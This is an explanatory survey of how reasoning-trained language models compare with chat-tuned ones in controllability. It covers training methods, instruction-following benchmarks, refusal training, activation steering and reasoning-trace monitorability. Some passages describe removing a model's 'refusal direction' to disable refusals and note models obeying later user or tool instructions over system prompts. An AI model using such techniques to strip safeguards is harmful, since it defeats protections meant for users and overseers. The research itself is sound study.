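# How reasoning-trained language models differ from chat-tuned models in controllability

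## What is a reasoning-trained model, and what does controlling one mean?

A reasoning-trained model is a language model that has learned to write an extended chain of thought before it gives its final answer. This chain of thought, which the model writes between thinking markers, is called its reasoning trace. A chat-tuned model, also called instruction-tuned, has learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and it answers without a separate reasoning stage. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) made reasoning-trained models widely known, and most leading developers now offer them.

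Controllability is how reliably a chosen intervention produces the intended change in a model's behaviour. The intervention may be an instruction in the prompt, training on which requests to refuse, further fine-tuning, or a direct change to the numbers inside the network while it runs. Researchers developed most of these methods on chat-tuned models, where the opening words of the output ("Sorry" or "Sure") commit the model to refusing or complying. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a reasoning-trained model writes a long text before it answers, and that whether it refuses or complies can be decided at any point in that text. It is therefore an open question whether each of these methods still works on reasoning-trained models.

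### From base model to chat-tuned model

Both kinds of model begin as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model continues whatever text it receives. It does not reliably answer questions, and developers have not yet trained it to refuse certain requests.

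*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes the conventional next steps, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, each response is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. When the score comes from a second model fitted to people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers also or instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on existing pairs of a better and a worse response. Developers use these same methods to teach refusal, through example refusals of harmful requests and rewards for safe responses, so a model's refusals depend on the data its developers chose to include.

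### Three routes to a reasoning-trained model

A reasoning-trained model's output has a fixed order of prompt, trace and answer. The model writes the trace and the answer in the same way, one token at a time, and every token of the answer depends on both the prompt and the trace. In symbols:

p(trace, answer | prompt) = p(trace | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, trace)

The simplest way to train a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the objective in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. As in ordinary fine-tuning, the model is adjusted to assign a higher probability to each token of the target text, given the tokens before it. The only difference is that the target text is a long rationale followed by the answer. Because the rationale is so much longer than the answer, it can dominate training, so one method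 in their survey leaves the rationale out of the objective.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no example traces. It rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. Guo and colleagues used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from the base model. For each question the model generated 16 outputs. A rule gave credit for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning between the thinking markers, and the algorithm then compared each output with the rest of its group:

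advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the credit for format. Each correct output therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct outputs, including the trace, and lowers it in the wrong ones, regardless of what the trace contains.

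After 10,400 steps of this training, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces had grown much longer, but they mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read. On IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as limits on length or format, R1-Zero scored 46.6%. The finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, after Guo and colleagues had added fine-tuning on a few thousand readable traces, more reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. R1-Zero and R1 share a base model and are both reasoning-trained, yet their IFEval scores differ by 37 points, so a general claim about reasoning training has to hold for both.

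Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on reasoning traces written by a stronger one, the teacher. DeepSeek made a family of students this way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists four built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter one built on Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek reports that they did better than the small models it tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. In a more elaborate form, the student writes the text, and training then moves its token probabilities towards those the teacher would have assigned. The Qwen Team (2025) found in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* that distilling its small models took about a tenth of the computing time of the full training sequence.

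The training routes overlap in practice. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think model on about 2.27 million examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) reports that the traces came largely from two stronger reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so the supervised stage was a kind of distillation. The laboratory then applied preference training and reinforcement learning. It also used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on OLMo 3 Instruct, the chat-tuned member of the family, so that method does not distinguish reasoning-trained models from chat-tuned ones.

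Hybrid models can answer with or without a reasoning trace. The Qwen Team trained its largest Qwen3 models for reasoning first, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of examples with and without traces. A flag in the user's message or the system prompt selects the mode. Developers can also make the model skip reasoning by placing an empty pair of thinking markers at the start of its turn. The smaller Qwen3 models acquired both modes from the larger ones by distillation, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains. A user can also cap the length of the trace. At the limit, the software inserts a notice that time is short, and the model answers from what it has written so far. The Qwen Team did not train the model to answer from an unfinished trace, but the ability appeared once the model could work in both modes. Qwen has since released separate versions too, and the *Qwen3-VL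 Technical Report* (2025) compares its models with the Instruct and Thinking editions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

### What it means to control one

Controllability has to be defined lever by lever, because a model may respond well to one and badly to another.

When prompts are used to control a model, controllability is the share of cases in which the output obeys the instruction. An instruction to a chat-tuned model can apply only to the answer. For a reasoning-trained model, it can apply to the answer, the reasoning trace or both ("think in French, reply in English"), and the model can obey it in one but not the other. Trace compliance is the share of reasoning traces that obey an instruction about the trace itself.

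Refusal training is meant to teach a model which requests to refuse and which to answer, so a single score cannot describe how well it works. A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful requests but is useless. Controllability here means that training on a chosen set of refusals and permitted answers leads the model to refuse new harmful requests and still answer new harmless ones. Some developers do this training through the model's reasoning trace, as in deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason over a written safety policy.

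Further fine-tuning is controllable to the extent that it produces the new behaviour where the developer wants it and leaves other behaviour unchanged. This can fail in hybrid models. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes mathematics training that improved Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode. With thinking switched on, the same trained model did not consistently outperform the original.

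The remaining way to control a model works on its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. A language model consists of a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-8B). For each token, a vector (a long list of numbers) passes up through the stack, and each layer uses the vector to compute a contribution, which it adds to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Many properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors. A linear probe tests for such a direction with a simple classifier, which uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict, for example, whether a prompt is harmful. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to extract.

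Activation steering changes the activation vector x while the model runs. One version adds a multiple of a direction v, turning x into x + αv, where α sets the strength. Another removes a direction by subtracting the part of x that lies along it. A much-studied example is the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers. Control in this sense means that behaviour changes steadily with α while the model stays coherent and capable. A successful probe does not guarantee such control. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a probe could still read a distinction in a distilled reasoning model, although adding the corresponding direction had no steady effect on the model's answers.

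Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or explain what a model does by reading its reasoning trace. Unlike controllability, it does not require the ability to change what the model does. A model might ignore every instruction about how to reason yet state clearly beforehand that it will refuse, which would make it hard to steer but easy to monitor. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B comes fairly close to this. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated several traces per request and several answers per trace, and found that the model's refusal or compliance hardly varied once they fixed the trace. The trace therefore carries nearly all the information about the outcome, though this alone does not prove that a human reader could extract it. Removing the refusal direction also disabled refusal less reliably than it does in chat-tuned models. Conversely, a chat-tuned model may obey every instruction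 but offer no trace to read.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

Training for one purpose tends to shift other behaviour. Behavioural drift is how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it is compared with, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new model P and a reference model Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln[P(y) / Q(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. Take a single harmful request and only two outputs. The chat-tuned model Q refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. After reasoning training, the new model P refuses with probability 0.6 and complies with probability 0.4. Then

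KL(P‖Q) = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31

Identical models would give zero. The order matters, because swapping P and Q gives about 0.23. The measure also doesn't show whether a change is for the better, so a model that moved from 60% refusals to 90% would count as having drifted too.

The divergence adds up over tokens, so an average difference of 0.01 per token comes to 1 over a 100-token reply and 50 over a 5,000-token trace. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use this measure to audit converted models, and split the total into a part for the trace and a part for the answer given the trace. The trace part can be large even when the answer part is close to zero. A chat-tuned model assigns low probability to a long, rambling trace because it never writes one, so some of the measured drift reflects the format. For 1.5-billion-parameter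 models on a set of questions about current events, the divergence between the base model and the chat-tuned model was about 13. A model fine-tuned on traces diverged from its chat-tuned counterpart by 294, and one trained with reinforcement learning by only 8.

### What a fair comparison needs

A matched pair is a reasoning model and a chat model that share a base model or architecture and are compared on the same test. Sharing a base model removes differences in size and pretraining, but the two models can still differ in their post-training data, especially their safety data. If the comparison is about refusal, the safety data should be equivalent in both models.

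The test itself can also favour one model. Guo and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt consistently worsened DeepSeek-R1's performance, so a test that gives them to both models handicaps the reasoning model. A tight limit on output length also handicaps it, because a trace cut off by the limit yields no answer. Scorers must also decide whether to judge the trace or only the final reply. Scores vary by chance as well. Ettinger and colleagues repeated their evaluations and found that IFEval scores typically varied by about 0.9 points between runs of the same model, so a one-point gap on that test isn't meaningful.

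No public pair meets every condition. The three pairs that researchers use most have different faults, so a result that holds across all three deserves more trust than a large effect in only one.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have the same architecture and pretraining, but they were fine-tuned separately from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning. The distilled model therefore never had the refusal training in Meta's chat tuning to lose, although many studies treat it as the Instruct model with reasoning added. DeepSeek also documented no safety training of its own for the distilled models. Its breakdown of the 804,745 fine-tuning samples used for R1 lists mathematics, code, science, logic and a "general" category of writing, factual questions and role-play.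 Three quarters of the samples are mathematics and code, and safety is not listed as a category.

DeepSeek trained the teacher, R1, for safety only in its last stage, using a reward model built from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek drew the reasoning samples from an earlier checkpoint. If the students learned from this same collection, as the matching count suggests, most of their material predates the safety stage. The distilled Llama does refuse some harmful requests, perhaps because it learned to from the general samples. But when it complies with such requests more often than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lack of safety data explains the gap at least as well as reasoning does. Separating these explanations would require a third model, Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the same samples with the reasoning traces removed. Without it, comparing the pair can show that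 a method works on one model and fails on the other, but not that reasoning is the cause.

The same caution applies to other distilled students. Kini and colleagues pair DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But DeepSeek built its small Qwen students on specialised mathematics models (the 7-billion one on Qwen2.5-Math-7B), so the chat-tuned model in that pair is related to the reasoning model but was not its starting point.

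**OLMo 3 Instruct and OLMo 3 Think.** Missing safety data is much less of a problem with this pair. The Allen Institute published its training data, which show that both models learned from the same three collections of safety prompts, with about 90,000 examples for the 7-billion-parameter Think model and 110,000 for Instruct. There is still a gap between the models' overall safety scores, which the institute measured after each training stage and which are shown below (higher is better).

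| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 (version 3.0), 83.6 (version 3.1) |
| Instruct 32B (version 3.1) | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The Think and Instruct models share training prompts, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning traces and replies for the Think model's safety examples, while the Instruct data draw on other models, including GPT-4.1. If R1 is more permissive than those models, the Think model will be more permissive than the Instruct model.

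The Instruct model has also had reasoning training. Its base model was trained on some thinking traces before post-training, and the institute started chat tuning from the Think model's supervised checkpoint because this gave better results. In a trial at 7 billion parameters, starting there raised IFEval from 81.0 to 84.7. The pair therefore compares a model that still writes traces with one that learned to write them and was then trained to answer directly. This comparison does not show how a chat-tuned model with no reasoning training would behave. Reasoning training need not do lasting damage, though, since chat tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter checkpoint's safety score from 65.8 to 89.5.

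The size of the measured gap also depends on which checkpoint is tested. The institute produced version 3.1 of the 32-billion-parameter Think model by continuing version 3.0's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, on mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The safety score rose by nearly 15 points, which reduced the gap to Instruct to about a third of its earlier size.

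**Qwen3 with thinking on and off.** Both modes use the same weights, so differences in size, pretraining or training history cannot explain differences between them. In the tests by Ettinger and colleagues, Qwen3-32B scored 69.0 for safety with thinking on and 81.6 with it off. Missing safety data cannot directly explain this gap, though it might for the distilled Llama. But the two modes were trained on different examples, because the Qwen Team assembled the non-thinking data separately. The switch therefore selects between two trained behaviors as well as turning the reasoning trace on or off.

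Comparing a model's two modes also leaves the effects of reasoning training on the weights untested, because they are present in both modes. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) suggests that a Qwen3 model with thinking disabled may still draw on its earlier reasoning training without showing it, so its experiments use the base models as students. The empty thinking block also complicates studies of activations because it changes the text just before the answer. Liu and Sreedhar found that directions measured there in one mode did not carry over to the other. The Qwen Team also recommends different settings for each mode, including a sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without. A study that follows these recommendations therefore changes more than the reasoning trace.

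## Do reasoning-trained models follow instructions about their answers less well?

Many early reasoning-trained models followed instructions about their answers less well than chat-tuned models. Scores fall a long way when developers retrain a good chat-tuned model on reasoning traces that contain few instructions to follow. Switching thinking on in a model trained for it usually changes the overall score by a few points, in either direction. This evidence is narrower than the conclusion of one May 2025 study that models tend to become less obedient as their reasoning improves, though a second study that month also linked reasoning to worse instruction following. These results are for final answers. Compliance inside the reasoning trace is much lower, under 25% even for the best model in *ReasonIF* (2025).

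### Mathematics problems with instructions attached

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark of 420 prompts that each combine a mathematics problem with one to three instructions about the form of the response. The problems range from primary-school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME competition problems. The instructions come from 15 constraints that a short program can check. They cover length ("less than 500 words"), vocabulary and language, format (no commas, exactly three bullet points) and how the response begins or ends.

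Two scores measure compliance. For a prompt with n constraints, let I(Cᵢ) be 1 if the response satisfies constraint i and 0 if it does not. Then

hard accuracy = I(C₁) × I(C₂) × … × I(Cₙ)

soft accuracy = [I(C₁) + I(C₂) + … + I(Cₙ)] / n

Suppose a prompt asks for a solution in under 500 words, without commas, that ends with the phrase "Any other questions?". The model writes 300 words without a comma but adds a sentence after the closing phrase. The response's hard accuracy is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, and its soft accuracy is 2/3. The benchmark averages each score over all prompts and separately records whether the mathematics is right.

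Fu and colleagues tested 23 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached a hard accuracy of 50.71% and a soft accuracy of 67.06%. Size was a poor predictor of compliance across model families. Qwen3-4B had a hard accuracy of 44.05%, compared with 41.43% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Compliance also fell on harder problems, with Qwen3-14B obeying every constraint on 71% of the GSM8K prompts and 20% of the AIME prompts. The limit of 16,384 tokens per output may explain some of that drop, since a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning gives no answer to check.

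The constraints also lowered mathematical accuracy in 21 of the 23 models. Qwen3-14B solved 71.43% of the problems without constraints and 64.29% with them. DeepSeek's distilled models lost between 19% and 40% of their correct answers, while Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B lost less than 4%.

These numbers are low, but they do not show that reasoning is responsible, because the main results include no general-purpose chat-tuned model for comparison on the same prompts.

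### What reasoning training and longer traces do to compliance

Fu and colleagues also trained four Qwen2.5 base models themselves. They used fine-tuning on about 18,000 mathematics traces generated by QwQ-32B, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or one after the other. One variant of the reinforcement learning added a small reward for using thinking markers. The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B.

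| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Hard accuracy on MathIF (%) | Average mathematics score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Fine-tuning on traces | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 32.82 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement learning only, with credit for format | 14.52 | 24.80 |

Fine-tuning on traces halved this model's hard accuracy, from 67 prompts out of 420 to 33. The other three base models started at 10% or lower and changed by at most nine prompts, which is too little to conclude much from. None of the four had any chat tuning to lose, and the reinforcement learning did not reward following instructions. The experiment therefore shows the effect of training for mathematics alone.

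Longer traces also seemed to reduce compliance. When Fu and colleagues grouped the outputs of three models by trace length, compliance fell from the shortest group to the longest. Difficulty could explain some of this, because hard problems produce longer traces and also have lower compliance. A better test kept the problems fixed. Each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to end its trace on a GSM8K problem, the software appended "Wait" and made it continue. Soft accuracy fell as the number of forced extensions rose from two to eight.

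They then gave the same model more reinforcement learning with different caps on output length. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, hard accuracy rose from 17.14% to 19.05%, while the average mathematics score dropped from 36.13% to 28.73%. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, hard accuracy dropped to 14.29% and the mathematics score rose to 39.82%. The difference in hard accuracy between these two caps amounts to only 20 MathIF prompts, and the caps in between (2,000 and 4,000 tokens) gave nearly equal compliance, so this is weak evidence that compliance falls steadily as the cap rises.

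One possible explanation is that the model makes less use of the instruction because a trace of thousands of tokens separates it from the answer. To test this, Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, but its mathematics score fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports that intervening in the trace also raised the scores of DeepSeek's distilled Llama models on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, by 8.88% at 8 billion parameters and 1.85% at 70 billion. Neither result rules out that a reminder just before the answer would also help a chat-tuned model.

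### Asking a model to think first

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested 15 models, most of them chat-tuned, on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose parts can depend on one another. They ran each model with and without a prompt to think step by step about the constraints. The prompt lowered every model's score on ComplexBench and all but one model's score on IFEval. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the largest fall on IFEval, from 75.2% to 59.0%.

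This study contains only two comparisons of a reasoning-trained model with its chat-tuned counterpart, though people often cite it as evidence about reasoning-trained models. The losses in those two comparisons are much smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without extended thinking and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2%, and DeepSeek-R1, which shares its base model, scored 83.3%. On ComplexBench, the scores within each pair differed by less than a point. The serious losses that a thinking prompt can cause in a model that has not learned to reason at length therefore need not appear in one that has.

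Li and colleagues read all 541 IFEval prompts and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench to see where thinking made a difference. Thinking helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements. One prompt required a cover letter ending exactly with a phone number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answering directly, put a full stop after the number and failed. With thinking, it left the full stop out after reasoning that nothing could follow the number. Thinking hurt when the model planned the content but neglected a simple rule, such as a word limit, or added a helpful comment or translation that broke a rule.

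Some of the measured harm may come from the scoring. In one example from Li and colleagues, the prompt asks for an Italian haiku without commas. The haiku written after thinking has no commas, but they count it as a failure because the reasoning text contains some. A user who sees only the haiku would consider it a success.

They also measured attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens as it produces each new one. For every token of the answer, they averaged the weight on the words that state the constraints, and compared the two runs:

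attention drop = average weight when answering directly − average weight when answering after thinking

Attention dropped in most cases, and it dropped more where thinking had made the answer worse. Some drop is almost inevitable because attention weights sum to one over all the visible text. If they were spread evenly, each of 200 tokens would get 0.005, and after another 200 tokens of thinking each would get 0.0025. The larger drop in the worse cases is more informative, but it is only a correlation and comes from very small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters). The length of the thinking text had almost no relation to how much thinking helped or hurt, with correlations between −0.18 and +0.15 across the models. This seems to conflict with the MathIF results, but the prompts here don't include a hard problem that would lengthen the thinking.

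Four remedies had mixed success:

- Adding worked examples of correct behaviour gave modest gains in some models and large losses in others.
- Having the model review its own answer raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 57.7% to 74.3% on IFEval, above the 63.6% it scored without thinking. It made the weakest models worse, and most models lost ground on ComplexBench.
- Letting the model decide whether to think worked better on ComplexBench than on IFEval. Models chose to think too often.
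- A separate classifier, trained for each model to predict when thinking would help, was the most consistent. It lifted Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 59.0% to 69.7%, still short of the 75.2% it scored by never thinking.

### Does better reasoning cost obedience?

Fu and colleagues describe a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following. Their best evidence comes from comparing three reasoning-trained models with the chat-tuned models they were made from. They tested the models on IFEval and on FollowBench, which has more varied instructions and uses GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

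| Chat-tuned model → reasoning-trained model | IFEval (%) | FollowBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.38 → 78.74 | 61.82 → 49.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → s1-32B | 80.96 → 58.04 | 60.12 → 51.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct → OlympicCoder-32B | 80.03 → 57.11 | 59.14 → 46.70 |

The losses are large and consistent. In each pair, the developers trained a finished chat model further on reasoning traces. As with the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama, there is no control model trained without the traces, so fine-tuning on a narrow set of mathematics or code might have caused the losses by itself.

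Another pair of models in MathIF shows the opposite result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is reasoning-trained, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct both come from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The distilled model solves more of the unconstrained problems (65.24% against 46.90%) and also follows instructions more often, with a hard accuracy of 26.43% against 9.05%. The 1.5-billion-parameter versions show the same pattern (17.14% against 7.62% hard accuracy), so better reasoning does not always come with worse instruction following.

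This pair does not show that reasoning improves instruction following either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct is specialized for mathematics and is a weak chat model. It also has no thinking markers, so its working is part of the response. A single comma in the working can therefore break a rule that a model with a separate trace would satisfy. The result reverses when the distilled 7-billion-parameter model is compared with a general chat model. Li and colleagues measured 30.9% on IFEval for the distilled model and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

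The training data seem to explain weaker instruction following better than reasoning itself does. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.76% on MathIF. Fu and colleagues' fine-tuning on long mathematics traces lowered the score to 8.09%, while DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the same base model, also on long traces, raised it to 26.43%. Fu and colleagues used 18,000 samples, all mathematics, while DeepSeek used many more and included general subjects. The two training methods differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered, but both produce a model that reasons at length, so the reasoning cannot account for the gap between their scores.

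The rest of the MathIF results don't look like a general trade-off either. Across the 23 models, accuracy on the unconstrained problems and hard accuracy have a correlation of about +0.77, partly because larger models tend to be better at both. Fu and colleagues also point out that fewer responses are both correct and compliant than are only correct or only compliant, but chance alone would produce that pattern. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solves 36% of the constrained problems and follows the constraints on 22% of them. If the two were unrelated, 8% of its responses would be both correct and compliant, 28% only correct and 14% only compliant.

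A smaller trade-off remains when a model has to solve a problem and follow a constraint in the same response. Nearly every model did worse at mathematics under constraints, and repeating the constraint improved compliance but lowered accuracy. This doesn't imply that training a model to reason better will make it follow instructions less well.

### Newer models with thinking on and off

The cleanest way to test whether thinking itself affects instruction following is to run the same weights with thinking on and off. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) did this on IFEval with five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, removing the thinking trace before scoring. The scores below are the share of prompts on which the model satisfied every constraint.

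| Model | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) | Change (points) | Prompts that changed between pass and fail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 11.5 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06 | 49.72 | +1.66 | 24.4 |
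| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | +3.33 | 21.6 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 0.00 | 23.5 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98 | 72.46 | +1.48 | 18.9 |

Every Qwen3 model did slightly worse with thinking, while the Hunyuan models did the same or better. Qwen3-14B's score fell by three prompts. The last column matters more because it shows that between a tenth and a quarter of the prompts changed result, though the gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the total.

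Thinking helped models meet constraints that require counting or planning over the whole answer, such as a total number of words or a number of highlighted sections, but made them worse at constraints on exact form, such as no commas, all lowercase, or an exact closing phrase. Senthil Kumar called these groups Planning and Precision. In Qwen3, thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points for Planning constraints and lowered it by 8.5 points for Precision constraints. This split was partly guaranteed because the grouping was based on the Qwen3 results. The Hunyuan models were a fairer test, and all four showed the same split, with gains of 10.6 to 20.1 points on Planning and losses of 5.3 to 9.6 points on Precision.

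Part of the loss on exact form comes from longer answers, which offer more chances for a stray comma. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points. Those pairs exclude the cases where thinking changed the length most, so they may understate the effect. Senthil Kumar also took activations computed on the prompt in the mode that succeeded and copied them into the run that failed. For 52% of the Precision failures, at least one such copy repaired the failure, compared with only 31% of the Planning failures. That fits the idea that planning benefits from writing the trace itself, although the two groups contain different kinds of failure.

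A model may still reason with thinking switched off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models and found that, with thinking off, answers often still contained step-by-step reasoning, more so when questions were more open-ended. IFEval prompts are mostly open-ended, so the two modes may differ less than their labels imply. In Senthil Kumar's runs, the model also always chose the most probable next token, whereas the Qwen Team recommends some randomness in both modes.

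When separate models are compared, the reasoning model now often scores higher. Ettinger and colleagues measured 93.8% on IFEval for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 Think and 88.8% for OLMo 3.1 Instruct. On IFBench, a harder test with 58 constraints chosen to be unlike the usual training material, the scores were 68.1% and 39.7%. Much of the Think model's lead comes from its last training stage, reinforcement learning, which included rewards for following instructions. Before that stage, it scored 80.6% on IFEval and 34.4% on IFBench. In the same evaluations, Qwen3-32B scored 86.5% on IFEval with thinking and 87.5% without, a difference within the usual variation between runs.

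Two wider surveys find the same direction of effect but control for fewer differences between models. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted violations by 13 models in business question-answering tasks and concluded that reasoning models break fewer instructions. GPT-5 did best. But DeepSeek-R1 had 1,061 violations, close to the 1,121 of the older chat model GPT-4o, so a model's generation may matter more than whether it reasons. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3%, and the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 scores 82.9%. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored 23.8% on IFBench. The best reasoning models no longer show the broad deficit of early 2025, though some may still be weak at following instructions about exact form.

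### Worked examples in the prompt

A standard way to steer a chat-tuned model is to put a few solved examples before the question. DeepSeek found that this made R1 worse, and OpenAI advises against step-by-step prompts for its reasoning models. One explanation was that older examples were worse than the model's own reasoning. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *From Harm to Help*, using high-quality traces from DeepSeek-R1 as examples. For each question, they chose the most similar solved problems they could find.

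Accuracy still fell in all five Qwen3 and R1-distilled models. On the AIME 2025 competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three examples lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%. The distilled models had learned from R1's traces, so an unfamiliar style cannot explain the drop.

Wang and colleagues identify two failures in how models use examples. A model may treat a similar problem as the same problem and copy its steps, or it may fail to extract a method that would have helped. In one case of the first failure, the example and the question both involved the digits 1 to 8, and the model wrongly applied the example's rule about splitting digits into equal sums. They address these failures by having the model compare the two problems, write down what carries over, and then reason without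 seeing the example. This raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on AIME 2025 by 12.0 points over using no examples. It also raised GPT-4.1, a chat-tuned model, from 34.0% to 48.0%, so chat-tuned models can benefit too.

Chat-tuned models can gain from examples without such help. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), eight examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on easy logic problems from 71.0% to 79.7% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 83.0% to 87.7%. These problems are far easier than AIME and the examples are much shorter than an R1 trace, so the results are at most weak evidence of a difference from reasoning models.

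The kind of example matters as well. Li and colleagues used worked examples of how to obey constraints and found the opposite pattern, in which the examples helped a reasoning model and hurt a chat-tuned one. Compared with a thinking prompt alone, they raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's IFEval score from 13.7% to 22.0% and lowered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's from 77.3% to 44.5%.

A reasoning trace separates the prompt from the answer, and that distance may play a part here, as it may for constraints. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) studied tasks where a model must infer a pattern from examples. Performance generally declined as more text separated the examples from the answer, even when that text was filler, and it improved substantially when the reasoning came before the examples. Yet reasoning can also help a model use what it has read. In *CL-bench* (2026), which tests learning from new material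 in the prompt, more reasoning improved the performance of most of nine leading models, by 5.7% on average for Kimi-K2.

### System prompts and conflicting instructions

Developers usually give standing instructions in a system prompt, a message placed before the conversation. Models should normally follow these instructions even when a user or a document contradicts them. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether 14 open models do this, using instructions that cannot all be obeyed, such as two different naming styles for the same field. A program checked which instruction each reply followed.

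Thinking did not reliably make Qwen models more likely to follow the system prompt when it conflicted with a later instruction from the user, a tool or a saved note. Qwen3-14B followed the system prompt in 6% of decided cases with thinking off and 17% with it on, but for Qwen3.5-27B the share fell from 42% to 35%. Every Qwen model followed the later instruction in most conflicts, with thinking on or off. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which always reason, followed the developer's message in most of the conflicts they resolved. OpenAI had trained them to rank system, developer and user messages in that order, which is a likelier explanation than reasoning.

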